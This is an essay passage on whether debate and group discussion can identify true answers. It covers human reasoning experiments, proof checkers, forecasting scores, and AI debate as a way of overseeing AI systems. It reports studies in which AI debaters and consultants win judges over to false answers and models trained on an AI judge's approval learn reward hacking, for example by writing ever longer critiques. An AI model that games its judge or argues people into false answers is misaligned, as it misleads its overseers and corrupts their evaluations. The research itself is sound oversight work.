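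The 45% and 0% rates are weaker evidence of a good filter than they look, because only people who had already solved the problem read the bad arguments, and they are the hardest people to fool. In a later version with a different puzzle, everyone read an argument for each side, and 21 of the 50 people who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. So even where a two-line proof exists, a single sound argument may leave more than half of the people who need it unconvinced.

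In that version's puzzle, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people wrongly say that nobody can tell without knowing whether Linda is married. People who were very sure of the wrong answer were no harder to persuade than people who were less sure.

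Trouche and colleagues also changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct. They then showed people the same argument for "yes", which was no longer valid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly was persuaded by it. This control is worth copying because it can show whether listeners respond to an argument's logic or its wording.

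Discussion worked better than print. When 22 groups of Swiss students discussed the original puzzle, the share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. Eleven groups included someone who had solved it before the discussion, and all 11 adopted that person's answer. In five of them, a single student persuaded the others, who had all agreed on a different answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member had not solved the puzzle.

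The researchers excluded one more group, which rejected the correct answer even though one of its members had found it. Its members argued that widowed people, or people in civil unions, might be neither married nor unmarried. They understood the logic but did not accept the categories, so the group lacked a shared conceptual system. Moral philosophers have disputes like this all the time, and nobody can exclude those disputes from the sample.

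Groups can outperform their best member when they get regular feedback. In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), participants had to work out which of ten letters stood for which of ten numbers, and after every guess they learned whether it was right. Groups of three, four or five needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of people working alone.

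### Why it sometimes loses

Trouche and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to groups of French ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, 14 of the 15 groups with a correct member adopted the right answer. Only 8 of 13 did so on another, adapted from an old puzzle that asks how much profit a trader makes by buying a horse, selling it, buying it back at a higher price and selling it again. Where the correct children were less confident on average than those with another answer, just one group out of four adopted the right answer. The correct children had solved the problem for the right reasons, but may have found it hard to contradict a confident classmate. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, pairs of adults solved easy mathematical problems. They adopted the more confident partner's answer in all 24 cases where it was right, and in 7 of the 12 where it was wrong.

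Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, finds that people are more confident in the answer most people give, whether or not it is correct. On questions that most people get wrong, those who give the wrong answer are more confident than those who give the right one, so a group that follows its most confident members will tend to amplify the common mistake.

Majorities have a similar influence. In 1938 Robert Thorndike put true-or-false questions about art, geography, economics and other subjects to about 1,200 people, first alone and then in groups of four to six. Sunstein reports that groups moved towards the majority 79% of the time when most members were right and 56% of the time when most were wrong. A move towards the majority was only about 1.4 times as likely when the majority was right, so it is weak evidence that the majority was right. Groups gave the right answer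 66% of the time, against 62% for individuals. Someone who knows a fact about geography often can't prove it without an atlas, so the others can reasonably give more weight to the number of people who disagree.

Sunstein argues that a group can fail to learn what one of its members knows even when its discussion meets Habermas's conditions of sincerity and equal voice. A lone dissenter who hears several sensible people argue for the other side has good grounds to doubt their own view and keep quiet, so the group never hears what the dissenter knew.

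The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the engineer Francesco Bullo used a mathematical model of influence to explain why experiments on such groups have had mixed results, in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*. In the standard form of this model, each person's opinion changes in rounds:

next opinion = s × (weighted average of the group's current opinions) + (1 − s) × (own initial opinion)

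The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how open a person is to influence, and the weights measure how much the person listens to each of the others. Suppose Ana has the right answer, scored as 1, and Ben has the wrong one, scored as 0. Neither will change their mind, so s is 0 for both. Cara is completely open (s = 1) and gives Ana a weight of 0.3 and Ben 0.7. Cara ends up at 0.3, closer to the wrong answer. With the weights swapped, Cara ends up at 0.7. The equation has no term for truth, so the right answer has an advantage only if knowing it makes people harder to move or makes others listen to them more. A proof often does both. But as Friedkin says in Medina (2017), *The Dynamics of Opinion*, a person can be charismatic and ignorant, and charisma also makes others listen more.

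A demonstration may be less persuasive when the subject is moral, even where logic alone settles the question. Massolo and Traversi asked Argentine students whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. One set of eight arguments dealt with ordinary facts, and another had the same logical forms but was about abortion. Discussion raised accuracy from 71% to 78% on the factual set and from 67% to 77% on the abortion set. The truth-wins model best described the groups on factual arguments, while the majority model best described those on abortion. The researchers tentatively suggest that students may have argued about abortion itself instead of judging whether the arguments were valid.

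That contrast is less secure than it looks. When only one member had started with the right answer, the group adopted it in 27% of cases on factual arguments and in 7 cases out of 17 on abortion, so lone solvers did no worse on the moral topic. The sample also included few opponents of abortion, since 92% of the students were in favour. The factual arguments give firmer evidence that shared beliefs hinder group reasoning. When an invalid argument had a believable conclusion, groups were right only 44% of the time, slightly less often than individuals working alone (51%).

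Someone planning an AI-assisted reflection might rehearse it with simulated participants. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took records of 100 human groups discussing the Wason task and replaced each participant with an AI agent that began with that person's answer. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the AI groups in a chat mode and 96% in a reasoning mode. When Shao replaced the task's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "candle", nearly all the reasoning groups still agreed, and 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. Shao could tell that these answers were wrong because the Wason task has an answer key, but on a moral question the same unanimity might have been mistaken for success.

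### Mathematics, where nobody has to be persuaded

Lean is a computer language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical proofs. A small program checks each step against fixed logical rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how well it is written. The checker therefore replaces the group members who would otherwise have to recognise a correct solution. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than following the proof.

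According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 with an AI research system, which found the proof on the third day of a run. Under the theorem, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, after whom the conjecture is partly named, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have worked through and understood it. The certificate was enough to establish the theorem, and the experts' work let people understand why it is true.

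Mathematicians used to check a proof and come to understand it in the same way, by reading it. The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now ask for separate evidence of understanding, and every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

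A long reflection could use proof checkers for part of its task. Lean would have correctly identified which abortion arguments were valid, whatever the students thought about abortion. But it can show only that a conclusion follows from its premises, and moral opponents usually dispute the premises. An AI system could give people a valid ethical argument thousands of steps long, with one mistaken moral assumption near the beginning. Mathematicians can safely rely on a certified theorem they do not understand because the checker has verified its proof, but it would be unsafe to rely on the moral argument in the same way, since only human understanding can check its premises.

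### Forecasting, where the answer comes later

Forecasters who argue about whether a law will pass cannot prove the answer in advance, but once parliament has voted, they can all see who was closer. A *scoring rule* turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, and the rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The most common scoring rule for probability forecasts is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a law a 30% chance of passing scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it passes and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it fails.

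Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is p but reports q. The expected score is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when q equals p. If the forecaster believes the probability is 30%, reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 50% to seem cautious gives 0.25, and reporting 0% to seem decisive gives 0.30. Persuading everyone of a false prediction does not improve the forecaster's score.

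Collins points out that nobody can call a single 30% forecast right or wrong, because events with a 30% chance do sometimes happen. After a hundred such forecasts, we can see whether roughly 30 of the events occurred. We can also give more weight to people with better scores without following their reasoning, which reduces the power of fluent speakers.

Scoring forecasts only works if the questions resolve in time to be useful. Some questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where experts and skilled forecasters argued about threats to humanity, may not resolve until 2100. Moral questions have no resolution date. A tournament could ask what people will think in ten years about experiments on pigs, and that question would resolve, but it would reward forecasters for predicting which arguments will persuade people, whether or not those arguments are correct.

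### Which conditions fail in ethics

Whether people can demonstrate a moral claim depends partly on who is in the group. If everyone in the group thinks the best policy is the one that produces the most welfare, a question about health spending is largely a calculation, and a member who finds an error can show it to the others. A new member might think it is unfair to withhold treatment from the very ill, even when the money would do more good elsewhere. This person could follow every step of the calculation and still have no reason to accept the result. The group would then no longer share a conceptual system, although nobody had made a mistake in reasoning.

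Even people who agree on moral principles can lack the information they need to apply them. A utilitarian who wants to count the suffering of insects does not know whether insects suffer, and neither does anyone else.

People fail to recognise a right answer when they lack the necessary concepts. Trouche and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The problem required them to distinguish ordinary speed from angular speed, which they had presumably never learned to do, and the arguments for the wrong answer may have been quite sensible given what they knew. People in a long reflection might be in the same position when they assess an AI system's moral arguments. A physics teacher knows the answer and so can tell which pupils lack a concept, but when someone rejects a new moral argument, an observer often cannot tell whether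 they have misunderstood it or correctly judged it to be bad.

Finally, people who have the right answer may be unwilling or unable to defend it. People who opposed slavery in slave-owning societies sometimes risked their safety by saying so. Others may hold a correct view because they were raised with it and be unable to explain why it is correct, much as someone who guesses the answer to a puzzle cannot show the group why it is right.

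Researchers who study moral discussion also have no list of correct answers. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2019) reports two large experiments on whether a group's decision can be inferred from its members' initial beliefs. Researchers can measure this without knowing whether any group decided correctly.

### Splitting a mixed question

"How much should insect suffering count?" combines questions about behaviour, experience and value. A group could take it apart as follows:

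1. Turn the question into a decision, such as whether a regulator should make cricket farms adopt a quicker but more expensive method of slaughter.
2. Write down the claims that together would support an answer, including the ones that seem too obvious to state.
3. Check that the answer follows from them.
4. For each claim, have people on both sides name an observation that they would all accept as settling it, and say when it could be available.
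5. Send the claims that pass this test to whoever can make the observation.
6. Change the remaining claims one at a time to see which of them alter the decision.

For the cricket farms, the claims fall into three parts.

| Part | Example of a claim | What people can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and nervous systems | Crickets go on responding to heat for a minute under the present method | Nearly all of it, by experiment | Which responses are worth measuring |
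| Inference to sentience | Those responses involve a feeling of pain | Whether the responses fit predictions that simpler explanations do not make | Whether anything with those responses feels pain |
| Moral weight | A minute of cricket pain matters as much as an equally intense minute of human pain | Whether arguments for the claim are valid and their factual premises true | Whether the claim is right |

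Inferring that insects are sentient resembles the card game. Researchers can test whether an injured insect tends its wound, whether it will put up with heat to reach sugar, and whether a painkiller changes either behaviour. If an insect withdraws from heat in the same way whatever it stands to gain, that counts against the idea that it weighs pain against reward. But if it passes every test, some explanations that don't involve feeling will probably fit too. Insects, unlike humans, can't say what they feel, so researchers have no group of insects known to feel pain that they could use to check the tests.

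Some invented numbers show how the parts combine. Suppose the new method would spare a million crickets one minute of possible suffering each, and the regulator uses this formula:

human-equivalent minutes = crickets × minutes × chance of sentience × intensity × moral weight

Intensity is how strong a cricket's pain would be compared with a human's, if crickets feel pain. Moral weight is how much a cricket's pain counts compared with human pain of equal intensity. If the chance of sentience is 10%, the intensity is 0.01 and the moral weight is 1, the total is 1,000 minutes. If the moral weight is 0.01 instead, the total is 10 minutes.

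Suppose the regulator thinks the new method is worth its cost if it spares at least 100 human-equivalent minutes. Someone who uses a weight of 1 will support it, and someone who uses 0.01 will oppose it. Neither would change position if the measured time were two minutes instead of one, so another timing experiment would not help them agree. They need to discuss whether the moral weight is above or below 0.1, where the decision changes.

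The formula also contains moral assumptions. It treats a million tiny harms as equal to one large harm of the same total size, and a 10% chance of suffering as a tenth as bad as certain suffering. Many people reject at least one of these. The figure of 100 minutes is also a value judgement, though it looks like a budget item. If the group skips the second step of the procedure, it may mistake such assumptions for arithmetic.

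### Where facts and values mix

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate what can be checked from what cannot. Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary words describe and evaluate at once. Calling a method of slaughter cruel describes what it does to the animal and also condemns it, and the description is hard to separate from the condemnation. "Suffering" may be another such word. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even accepting a scientific hypothesis involves values, because how much evidence is enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A regulator who fears ignoring real pain will declare insects sentient on weaker evidence than one who fears ruining farmers.

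Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists can report probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, and leave the decision to others. The 10% chance of sentience in the formula is one such probability. Jeffrey's approach removes much of the difficulty, but someone must still decide which experiments to run and which behaviour counts as evidence.

The procedure can handle some claims that are not purely factual, because it requires only that the people who disagree would accept the same observation as settling the claim. People who disagree about whether a method is cruel can still agree on whether the crickets were moving after 40 seconds. But the replacement question may leave out what mattered. A cricket might be still and in pain, and a regulator who checked only for movement would then approve a method that paralyses crickets without sparing them pain.

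Splitting a question can also discard evidence. If the formula implied that the regulator should let a person die to spare a large enough colony of ants, many people would conclude that the formula was wrong. Williamson's point about principles supports them, since they may be more certain of that verdict than of any general rule for adding up harms. They could reasonably revise the moral weight or give up the assumption that tiny harms add up. But the verdict gives them no reason to change their estimate of how long a cricket keeps responding to heat. If the factual estimates are recorded before anyone calculates the total, others can see whether someone has changed them to avoid an unwelcome conclusion.

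## Testing the process on questions with known answers

Researchers can test debate on questions with known answers, such as what happened in a short story, even though nobody can check the outcome of a debate about how much a cricket's pain matters. If people who hear both sides usually answer correctly, the process has passed the test. Most experiments of this kind use *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

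### How the experiments work

The experimenter picks questions with known answers and hides the answers from the judge. One debater has to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. They exchange arguments for a few rounds, the judge picks an answer, and the experimenter counts how often the judge is correct.

That count means little by itself, because the judge might have known the answers already. The experimenter therefore also measures how often judges are right with no help and how often after *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge decides. The consultant defends the right answer in about half the sessions and a wrong one in the rest, and the judge doesn't know which.

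When a judge has to choose between one true answer and one false one, the judge's accuracy determines how often the filter accepts each. A judge who is right 80% of the time accepts the true answer 80% of the time and the false one 20% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

The case for debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A debater defending a false answer has to say something false or leave something out. The opponent can look for the weakest claim and show the judge what is wrong with it. The judge then needs to assess only that claim, which may be much easier than answering the original question. Suppose a debater says that a ship's captain dies in chapter two. The opponent can quote the captain giving orders in chapter five, and the judge can assess the claim without having read the book.

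This works only if the opponent can find the false claim and the judge can recognise that it is false once someone points it out. Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability include a similar ability to recognise solutions. The liar can also invent objections to the true answer, which the honest debater must refute within the same few rounds.

### Stories the judges could not read

The best-known success is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. The questions were about science-fiction stories, and only the debaters had the text. A program checked each passage they quoted and marked it as verified if it matched the story.

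| Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate raised the human judges' likelihood ratio from 1.5 to about 7. The judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues kept only the judgements made with at least 75% confidence, about two-thirds of the questions remained and 94% of the answers were right.

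The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive. A model wrote multiple versions of each argument, sometimes 16 or more, and a second model, which had not seen the story, selected the one it rated most likely to persuade a judge. This didn't require the answer key, because the only aim was to win. More persuasive debaters gained more from being assigned the right answer, so the judge was right more often when two copies of a strong debater argued with each other. A later result from Reedi and colleagues is consistent with this.

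In consultancy, by contrast, consultants who became more persuasive improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and judges' accuracy fell. Whether the same optimisation helped or harmed accuracy therefore depended on whether an opponent could reply.

The hidden text explains much of the success. Judges started with almost no information, and debaters could give them passages from the story that were certain to be genuine. In Khan and colleagues' tests, AI judges did best with the quotations alone, worse with both quotations and arguments, and worst with the arguments alone. The debaters' reasoning therefore helped the wrong side more than the right one. Without verified quotations, a debater could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was correct.

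The models had also been trained to be honest, and they often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The truth might have had less of an advantage if the debaters had not tended to concede.

### When the judge has the same information

If debate works mainly by passing on facts, it should help much less when the judge can already see everything relevant. Experiments led by Zachary Kenton in 2024 roughly matched this prediction. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate no longer reliably beat letting the judge answer alone.

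Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, report a worse result. They collected 620 expert-level exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right, then asked much weaker models to judge. After a debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time on average, about the same as guessing. When they instead read an independent explanation from each model, they were right 57.0% of the time. On the hardest set of questions, the judges were right in only 33% to 44% of debates, which suggests that the mistaken model was often more convincing.

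Jiang and colleagues prefer a method in which the models look for the exact point on which they disagree and may change their positions. Judges using this method were right 62.1% of the time, but they would have been right 64.6% of the time if they had always trusted the better model in each pair. Debate did slightly better than this method when the judges were stronger.

A third experiment helps explain why the results vary so much. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. A strong model proposed a solution. In the debate condition, a critic then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model, acting as the judge, decided whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in most earlier work, the critic could choose its side.

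The judges were scored with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well the judge identifies incorrect ones. If 80% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything, as Smith did with the widgets, gets 80% of verdicts right but scores only 0.44.

The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with consultancy, for three of the five pairs of models. For the other two pairs it made no difference. Two things separated the groups:

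- In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other pairs, they were about equally good.
- In the successful pairs, the judge checked what the critic said. In the others, it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead.

Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' written reasoning for signs of checking, such as working through the problem independently. Among correct verdicts, the successful judges checked 91% to 100% of the time when a critic was present. One of the unsuccessful judges checked 67% to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, so the critic's presence seems to have made it check less.

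Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so we can't tell from this experiment whether either would be enough alone. Five pairs is also a small sample. Still, the explanation fits the stories well, because a debater who has read the story knows more than a judge who hasn't, and a verified quotation needs no further checking.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions, which fits the results of Laughlin's card game. The benefit also came almost entirely from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides reply to each other left between 94% and 99% of the verdicts unchanged in the successful pairs, and the longer exchange did not make the verdicts more accurate.

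### Judges who already have opinions

People usually have a view on a moral question before they discuss it. The closest factual equivalent is a controversial claim on which judges already lean one way.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

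The arguments persuaded judges a great deal under consultancy, even though the drop was small. We can calculate how often judges accepted true and false answers before and after hearing the arguments from the number of sessions of each kind.

| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 62%, then 84% | 39%, then 63% | 1.6, then 1.3 |
| Debate | 63%, then 70% | 37%, then 30% | 1.7, then 2.3 |

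In the consultancy rows, the answer is the one the consultant defended. Consultants won far more agreement than debaters did, but almost equally for true and false answers. Debate changed fewer minds but widened the gap between the rates for true and false answers. A designer who measured only how many people changed their minds would have chosen consultancy.

Consultancy also left judges badly overconfident. If we treat their stated confidence as a probability of being right, their Brier score was 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% every time. After debate, the score was 0.231, only a little better than always saying 50%.

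The benefit was clearest for people with mainstream beliefs, who were right 71% of the time after debate and 56% after consultancy. Sceptics were right 69% of the time after debate and 64% after consultancy, a difference that chance could easily explain. Before the debates, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 64% and 62%, so the sceptics' general outlook had not misled them much about these claims. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the experiment doesn't show how people with strong opinions about the climate would respond.

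In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) made the starting beliefs more misleading. Their questions covered ten scientific and technical subjects, including supersonic aircraft and black holes. They first asked people about the subject in general and chose a sample in which roughly half held a false belief about it. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably also believe that the United States only researched them in the 1970s, when it actually banned supersonic passenger flights. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued about the specific question for three rounds of at most 100 words each.

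The five experiments had 507 human judges, but the main comparison used fewer. Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

Debate corrected many more people than it misled. About 21% of the judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. With consultancy, 20% switched to the right answer and 22.5% to the wrong one.

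This is good evidence that debate made these judges more accurate than they were beforehand, but weaker evidence that they ended up better than chance. With 92 judges, a result of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%. An experiment would need about 340 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 57.6% accuracy from a coin toss. People who began with the false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, so most of them were still wrong after the debate. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have specialists check them.

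Combining judges' votes helped. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and weighted their votes by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. When people discussed the debate with one another afterwards, accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63%.

### AI judges and panels of AI judges

A long reflection would be slow if people had to judge every argument, so designers will be tempted to let AI systems do some of the judging. Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with AI judges weaker than the debaters, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that could be chance. The accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

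Most of these models probably had the relevant facts from their training, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy and could lower it. But when Rahman and colleagues told a model to judge as a person with a particular background and particular beliefs about COVID-19, it was right after 78.5% of debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges.

Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges opposing general beliefs, put them on panels of three or seven, and let them discuss the debate. On panels made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority was more likely to give in to the majority when its own answer was right than when it was wrong.

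| Panel | Correct minority judges who gave way | Mistaken minority judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The correct judges on the uniform three-member panels had been more confident than the mistaken ones, so lower confidence does not explain why they gave way. They may have faced better arguments for the wrong answer, or the model may be less likely to give up a false belief when instructed to hold it. The reversal on varied panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. The judges on those panels had different underlying models and different personal backgrounds assigned by the researchers, so either difference could have caused the reversal.

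Requiring the uniform panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. The requirement gave the majority more power over members who were right, although designers often treat consensus as a safeguard.

### Training debaters to win

The models discussed so far had learned everything before the debate began. Developers may also train models on the judge's verdicts, which makes the judge's mistakes matter far more. A model produces many answers, receives a reward when the judge approves, and gradually becomes more likely to produce whatever earned approval. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model can learn to exploit them, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

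*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate training on mathematics problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. One model solved problems, and a weaker judge, which stayed fixed throughout training, decided whether the solutions were right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge approved less of the solution. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, not for training.

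Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept roughly the same accuracy for much longer, and the solutions stayed near their best level. That level was 74.7% correct, compared with 72.6% without a critic. A model trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

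The two points matter less than the stability. Developers need an answer key to see the peak and stop there, because otherwise they would see only the rising approval, which looks like progress. Participants in a moral inquiry could likewise mistake their growing satisfaction with the arguments for progress.

Debate alone did not remove the danger. In early trials with no limit on length, the critic won nearly every exchange by writing more and more. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critics to 150 words, though such a limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. They now expect players trained through debate to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They knew the limit worked because they could compare the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Moral questions have no answer key, so a critic that wins every exchange might be exploiting the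 judge or might be right.

Telling some critics to be fair and confirm correct solutions had little effect. They were still rewarded for winning, so they learned to quibble anyway. When the researchers instead rewarded critics for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong, the critics learned only slowly. They could tell which solutions were correct, but couldn't easily get the judge to believe them.

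Kenton and colleagues warn against assuming that their results extend to value judgements. A judge can redo a calculation, but they expect that in subjective matters it may be much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible or flattering ones, because the judge has no objective answer to rely on.

### A checklist for designers

True answers were more persuasive in some of these experiments but not in others. Anyone who proposes a process of argument can find out which experiments it resembles by running it on questions with known answers and checking whether it meets the following conditions. No experiment has shown that all of them are necessary.

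1. True answers are easier to defend than false ones. Have the same debater argue both sides of each question against the same opponents, and compare how often it wins with the true answer and with the false one.
2. More skilful persuasion increases that advantage. Repeat the test with weaker and stronger debaters. If judges become less accurate as the debaters' skill rises, optimising the arguments further will do harm.
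3. Someone answers back. Run the same questions with a single advocate, and record how often judges accept true and false answers, since a count of changed minds would hide the difference.
4. Judges can verify some of the evidence. Remove the checked quotations or sources and see how far accuracy falls. A large fall means that the result depended on them.
5. The critic can tell right from wrong better than the judge can. Ask each of them separately to mark the same set of answers before any debate takes place.
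6. Judges actually check what they hear. Read their written reasons and count how many include a test or calculation of their own. Trouche and colleagues' control, which made a sound argument invalid, is also useful here.
7. Length and order don't decide the outcome. Swap the order of the speakers, then give one side more words, and see whether the verdicts change.
8. Panels don't silence members who are right. Record everyone's answer before the discussion, then compare how often correct and mistaken minorities give way.
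9. Confidence goes with accuracy. Judges' Brier score on two-way questions should be clearly below 0.25, and their most confident answers should be right most often.
10. The judges' accuracy survives training. Set aside some questions that play no part in the training, test the judges on them at regular intervals, and stop if accuracy falls while approval rises.

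## Asking whether a good record carries over to questions of value

Suppose a process of argument passes all ten checks on questions about short stories, exam problems and vaccines. Its designers then ask it whether it is morally acceptable to experiment on pigs. They know how often it accepts true and false answers to the questions they could mark, and they would like to assume that the rates are similar for questions like this one, which they can't mark.

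Philosophers have argued about this kind of inference since the 1990s, mainly when discussing *intuitions*, the judgements people make about a case without deriving them from a theory. The same arguments apply to an AI debate or a panel of AI judges.

### Calibrating a telescope

Moral philosophers often test principles against intuitions about cases and revise whichever seems less secure until the two fit together, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, thinks this method gets its authority from its resemblance to science, where researchers also adjust theories and observations to fit each other.

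But scientists can check the instruments that supply their observations. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his opponents could fairly ask whether the telescope had created them. Cummins says the proper response was to point it at something whose size, shape and colour people already knew, and see what it distorted. This is *calibration*, which means testing how reliable a source of judgements is by comparing it with something known independently.

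To calibrate intuitions, we would need an answer key. As Irikefe explains in *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions*, Cummins thinks the key would have to meet four conditions:

1. It covers the subject that the intuitions are about.
2. It does not come from the intuitions we are testing.
3. It does not come from another source that needs calibrating, such as the intuitions of experts.
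4. It does not rely on cases where everyone already agrees.

Cummins thinks that only a complete theory of a subject could supply a key for checking our intuitions about it. But someone who had a complete theory of fairness would already know which taxes are fair and wouldn't need intuitions about them. Cummins concludes that intuitions are useless as evidence, because we can't calibrate them until we have a theory that makes them unnecessary.

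Irikefe objects that eyesight would fail the same test. An optician tests your sight by comparing your answers with a chart, but the optician has to read the chart too. If a colleague tested the optician's eyes, somebody must have tested the colleague's, and eventually we reach a person whose eyes nobody has tested. Since vision is obviously a source of knowledge, the third condition must be too strict.

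This is a good objection to Cummins's standard, but it doesn't make intuitions as well supported as eyesight, which the other senses can check. Brian Weatherson points out that intuitions don't seem to divide into separate kinds that could check one another. Irikefe replies that the other senses need calibrating too. That is true, but two fallible sources that work in different ways would rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement is still some evidence that they are right.

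### Extending a partial answer key

Galileo's own case was also harder than Cummins suggests. Irikefe quotes Edouard Machery's observation that Galileo could test the telescope on towers but not on lunar mountains, which nobody had seen any other way. Opponents such as Martin Horky argued that the telescope might work on earth but mislead people about the sky. Galileo needed a reason to think that a telescope that showed towers correctly would also show the moon correctly.

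*Intuition & Calibration* (Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues, 2012) argues that a partial answer key can be enough if we have a reason to think the source is also reliable beyond it. The paper calls the part of the subject where we already know the answers the *certified basis*. A *theory of the instrument* is an account of how the source works that we can use to argue that its reliability extends further. For the telescope, the certified basis is the towers, and the theory is that lenses bend light the same way wherever it comes from.

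This kind of argument can sometimes justify great confidence in a claim that nobody will ever check. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have moved beyond the edge of the observable universe. We can't see them, but we know they still exist. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, explains why. According to well-tested physics, the edge depends only on how fast things recede from us and how fast information can reach us, so nothing happens to a star when it crosses. Someone who wants to trust a process of argument about pigs needs a similar explanation of why moving to a moral question makes no difference.

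Weinberg and colleagues doubted that philosophers had both a certified set of good judgements and a reason to think the same skill would carry over to new cases. Most people can tell that it is cruel to kick a dog for fun, so everyday judgements might serve as the certified set. But Weinberg and colleagues found no theory to show that people who make these judgements well will also judge philosophers' stranger cases well. For expert or carefully considered intuitions, they found plausible accounts of why an expert's skill would extend to new cases, but nobody has independently certified a set of such intuitions. They concluded that there was no good way to calibrate intuitions yet, though there might be one in future.

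### Irikefe's case for ordinary judgement

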